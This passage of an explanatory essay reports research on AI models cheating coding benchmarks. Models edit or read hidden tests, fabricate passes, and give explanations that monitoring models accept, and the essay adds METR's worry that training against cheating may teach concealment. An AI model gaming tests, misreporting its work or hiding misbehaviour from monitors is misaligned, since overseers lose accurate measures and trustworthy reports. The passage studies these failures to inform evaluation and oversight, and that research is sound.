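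Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48 percent. Rates were far lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent of tasks with one changed answer. Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, so capability is not the only influence. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a small firm's later tests on the LiveCodeBench tasks, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 percent, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 percent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 percent. These results are not comparable with the SWE-bench rates.

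*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the alterations had broken the test files. GPT-5's pass rate on the rest of the tasks with one changed answer would be about 90 percent instead of 76 if it passed none of the 54 broken ones, and about 72 percent if it passed all of them. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but GPT-5 cheated on most of these tasks either way.

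A model with a high pass rate on ImpossibleBench may cheat at a different rate on ordinary work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes between fabricating a pass when no honest solution exists, which ImpossibleBench measures, and taking a shortcut when an honest solution is available. ImpossibleBench also tests models only after training, so it cannot show what made them cheat. Rewards for passing tests are an obvious possible cause, but confirming this would require comparing models trained with and without such rewards.

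### Closing routes and offering a way out

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks, because seeing the tests also helps a model that is programming honestly. Haig's suggestion that teachers keep their marking criteria vague involves the same trade-off. When the models could read the tests but not change them, their performance on the original tasks recovered, and they could no longer cheat by editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing programs that gave different answers to the same question at different times, and they could still use most of these.

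The wording of the instructions strongly affected results on the simpler puzzles. When told only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85 percent of the puzzles with contradictory tests. When also told to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to tailor their programs to the tests, GPT-5 passed 1 percent and o3 passed 33 percent. The added instructions did not significantly change performance on the solvable versions. On SWE-bench, the strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

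The option to stop reduced it much further, to 9 percent. Without that option, a model that found a faulty test could only keep submitting programs and seeing which tests it had failed. Once they could stop, GPT-5 and o3 evidently did so in most cases instead of cheating. The option does relatively little harm on solvable tasks, and when a model uses it, the regulator can learn that the measure is broken. A similar arrangement would have been harder in Hanoi, where the people who knew about the rat farms were making money from them.

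More feedback had the opposite effect. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised the pass rate from 80 to 83 percent on solvable tasks and from 33 to 38 percent on tasks with contradictory tests. A model whose honest attempt fails has more chances to try another route, and each message about a failed test helps it find one.

Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated program before it can find a shortcut. Complexity may therefore add ways to bypass the goal while also making them harder to find.

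Other AI models assigned to look for cheating caught 86 to 89 percent of the dishonest passes on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. In one case, the task was to replace an outdated setting, but a test required it. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the setting and explained that this would preserve compatibility with older software, and the monitoring model accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the explanation was deliberately misleading or an honest misunderstanding.

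### Three scores for the same model

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours, regardless of how fast the model works.

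GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR defined cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task did not allow. On some tasks, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | What it assumes |
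|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | The remaining tasks are a fair sample |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | The model could have done these tasks honestly |

The last column is an interpretation of what each treatment implies about the model's ability to complete tasks without cheating. None of the three assumptions is reliable. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate that ability, because the model could have completed some of the tasks honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for finding an answer instead of working it out. Discarding them left METR without data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

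METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. The highest estimate was far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR considered none of the three a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so the scoring rule alone could move GPT-5.6 Sol from behind the leading models to far ahead of them.

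METR still concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of others in software and research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores are a second measure, but a weaker one than the national tests that exposed score inflation in Kentucky, because they came from the company whose product METR was assessing. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

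METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If a later model cheated much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Detected cheating is a proxy for dishonesty, and training a model to reduce it would reward concealment as well as honesty. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, which makes the model less likely to learn to disguise its intentions there. METR adds that an outside group needs deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model has become more honest or better at hiding, and evaluations before a release do not normally provide that access.
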